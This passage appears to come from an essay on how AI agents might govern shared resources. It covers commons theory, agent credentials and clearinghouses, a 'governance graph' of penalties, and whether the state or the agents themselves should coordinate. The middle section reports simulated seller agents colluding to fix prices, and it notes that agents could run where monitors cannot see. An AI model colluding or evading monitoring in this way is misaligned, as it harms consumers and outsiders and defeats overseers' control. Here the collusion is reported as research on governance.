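AI could make it cheaper to monitor shared resources and penalize overuse. The four homes that drained their shared electricity reserve could have agents that record every withdrawal, warn a home the first time it takes too much, and charge it the second time. An agent can do this monitoring all night for pennies, whereas monitoring a fishery used to take up a fisherman's day.

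The communities Ostrom studied had advantages that AI agents lack. Neighbours who fish the same lake for decades care about their reputations, but a principal can replace an agent that has a bad reputation with a new one under another name. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that tie each agent to a person or company responsible for it. They also want independent "clearinghouses" to handle deals between agents, watch for fraud and collusion, and limit harm to outsiders. But a clearinghouse funded by traders' fees would have little reason to protect people who never trade.

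A well-run cartel also meets Ostrom's conditions. Two petrol stations with clear membership, constant monitoring and growing penalties for price cuts could keep prices high for years. A group that governs itself well helps everyone only if it includes the people it affects or someone outside can stop it.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose an outside authority for such cases. A "governance graph" sets out which agents may act, what the system can observe, which actions it penalizes, and how it records and reviews evidence. The aim is to change the payoffs so that following the rules becomes each agent's best choice, whatever its goals. For the valley, this could be a fine that makes emitting unprofitable.

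A companion paper tested the idea on simulated sellers who could raise prices by producing less. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no governance and 5.6% of runs with the graph. A written instruction not to collude had no reliable effect, which suggests that penalties work better than instructions. But the researchers controlled the whole market, whereas real sellers could run their agents somewhere the monitors can't see. Whoever wrote the graph would also decide which cooperation counts as collusion.

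Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to help agents make agreements they can trust. In the thesis for ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, Obadia (2026) imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that can easily find partners, negotiate, and verify what others do. If the programme succeeds, the ten firms in the valley could agree to stop emitting and check that all of them had, but the petrol stations could use the same tools to fix prices.

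### How much should the state do?

Supporters of a decentralised approach want agents to do most of this coordination themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (2024) argues that developers can't build one system that serves every interest, so agents should serve their own users faithfully and "negotiate a broader alignment". Krier adds that officials can't know what each household knows, such as whose child has asthma or who minds noise on Sundays. A regulator with the power to settle everything is also a valuable target for lobbyists, and its mistakes affect everyone at once.

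The case for relying on the state starts from Kulveit's argument that citizens' agents won't match corporate ones, so people will need a state committed to empowering them. Unlike voluntary bargaining, a state can also impose the $50 levy that makes the furnace deal work, require every provider's agents to accept the same duties, and fund an advocate for people who aren't born yet.

The two positions partly overlap. Kulveit expects personal agents to help somewhat, and Krier relies on courts, legal limits and public money. Krier writes that someone who plans to release a dangerous pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with".

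Krier and Kulveit differ most over what to do with a state that already serves powerful interests. Krier calls today's democratic systems slow and captured, but hopes that agents can improve them through automated audits and constant information about what citizens want. That requires officials to accept scrutiny they could refuse. In Kulveit's account, a state needs a reason to stay committed to its citizens, and it would have less of one if most work and tax revenue came from AI.

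The decentralised approach looks better for small disputes. A band and its neighbour can settle a dispute over a Saturday rehearsal through their agents, and a city-wide noise rule would suit neither of them. When a decision needs the agreement of a million people, or most of the harm falls on people who can't be party to the agreement, voluntary bargaining does badly even with perfect agents, and a public authority has to decide.
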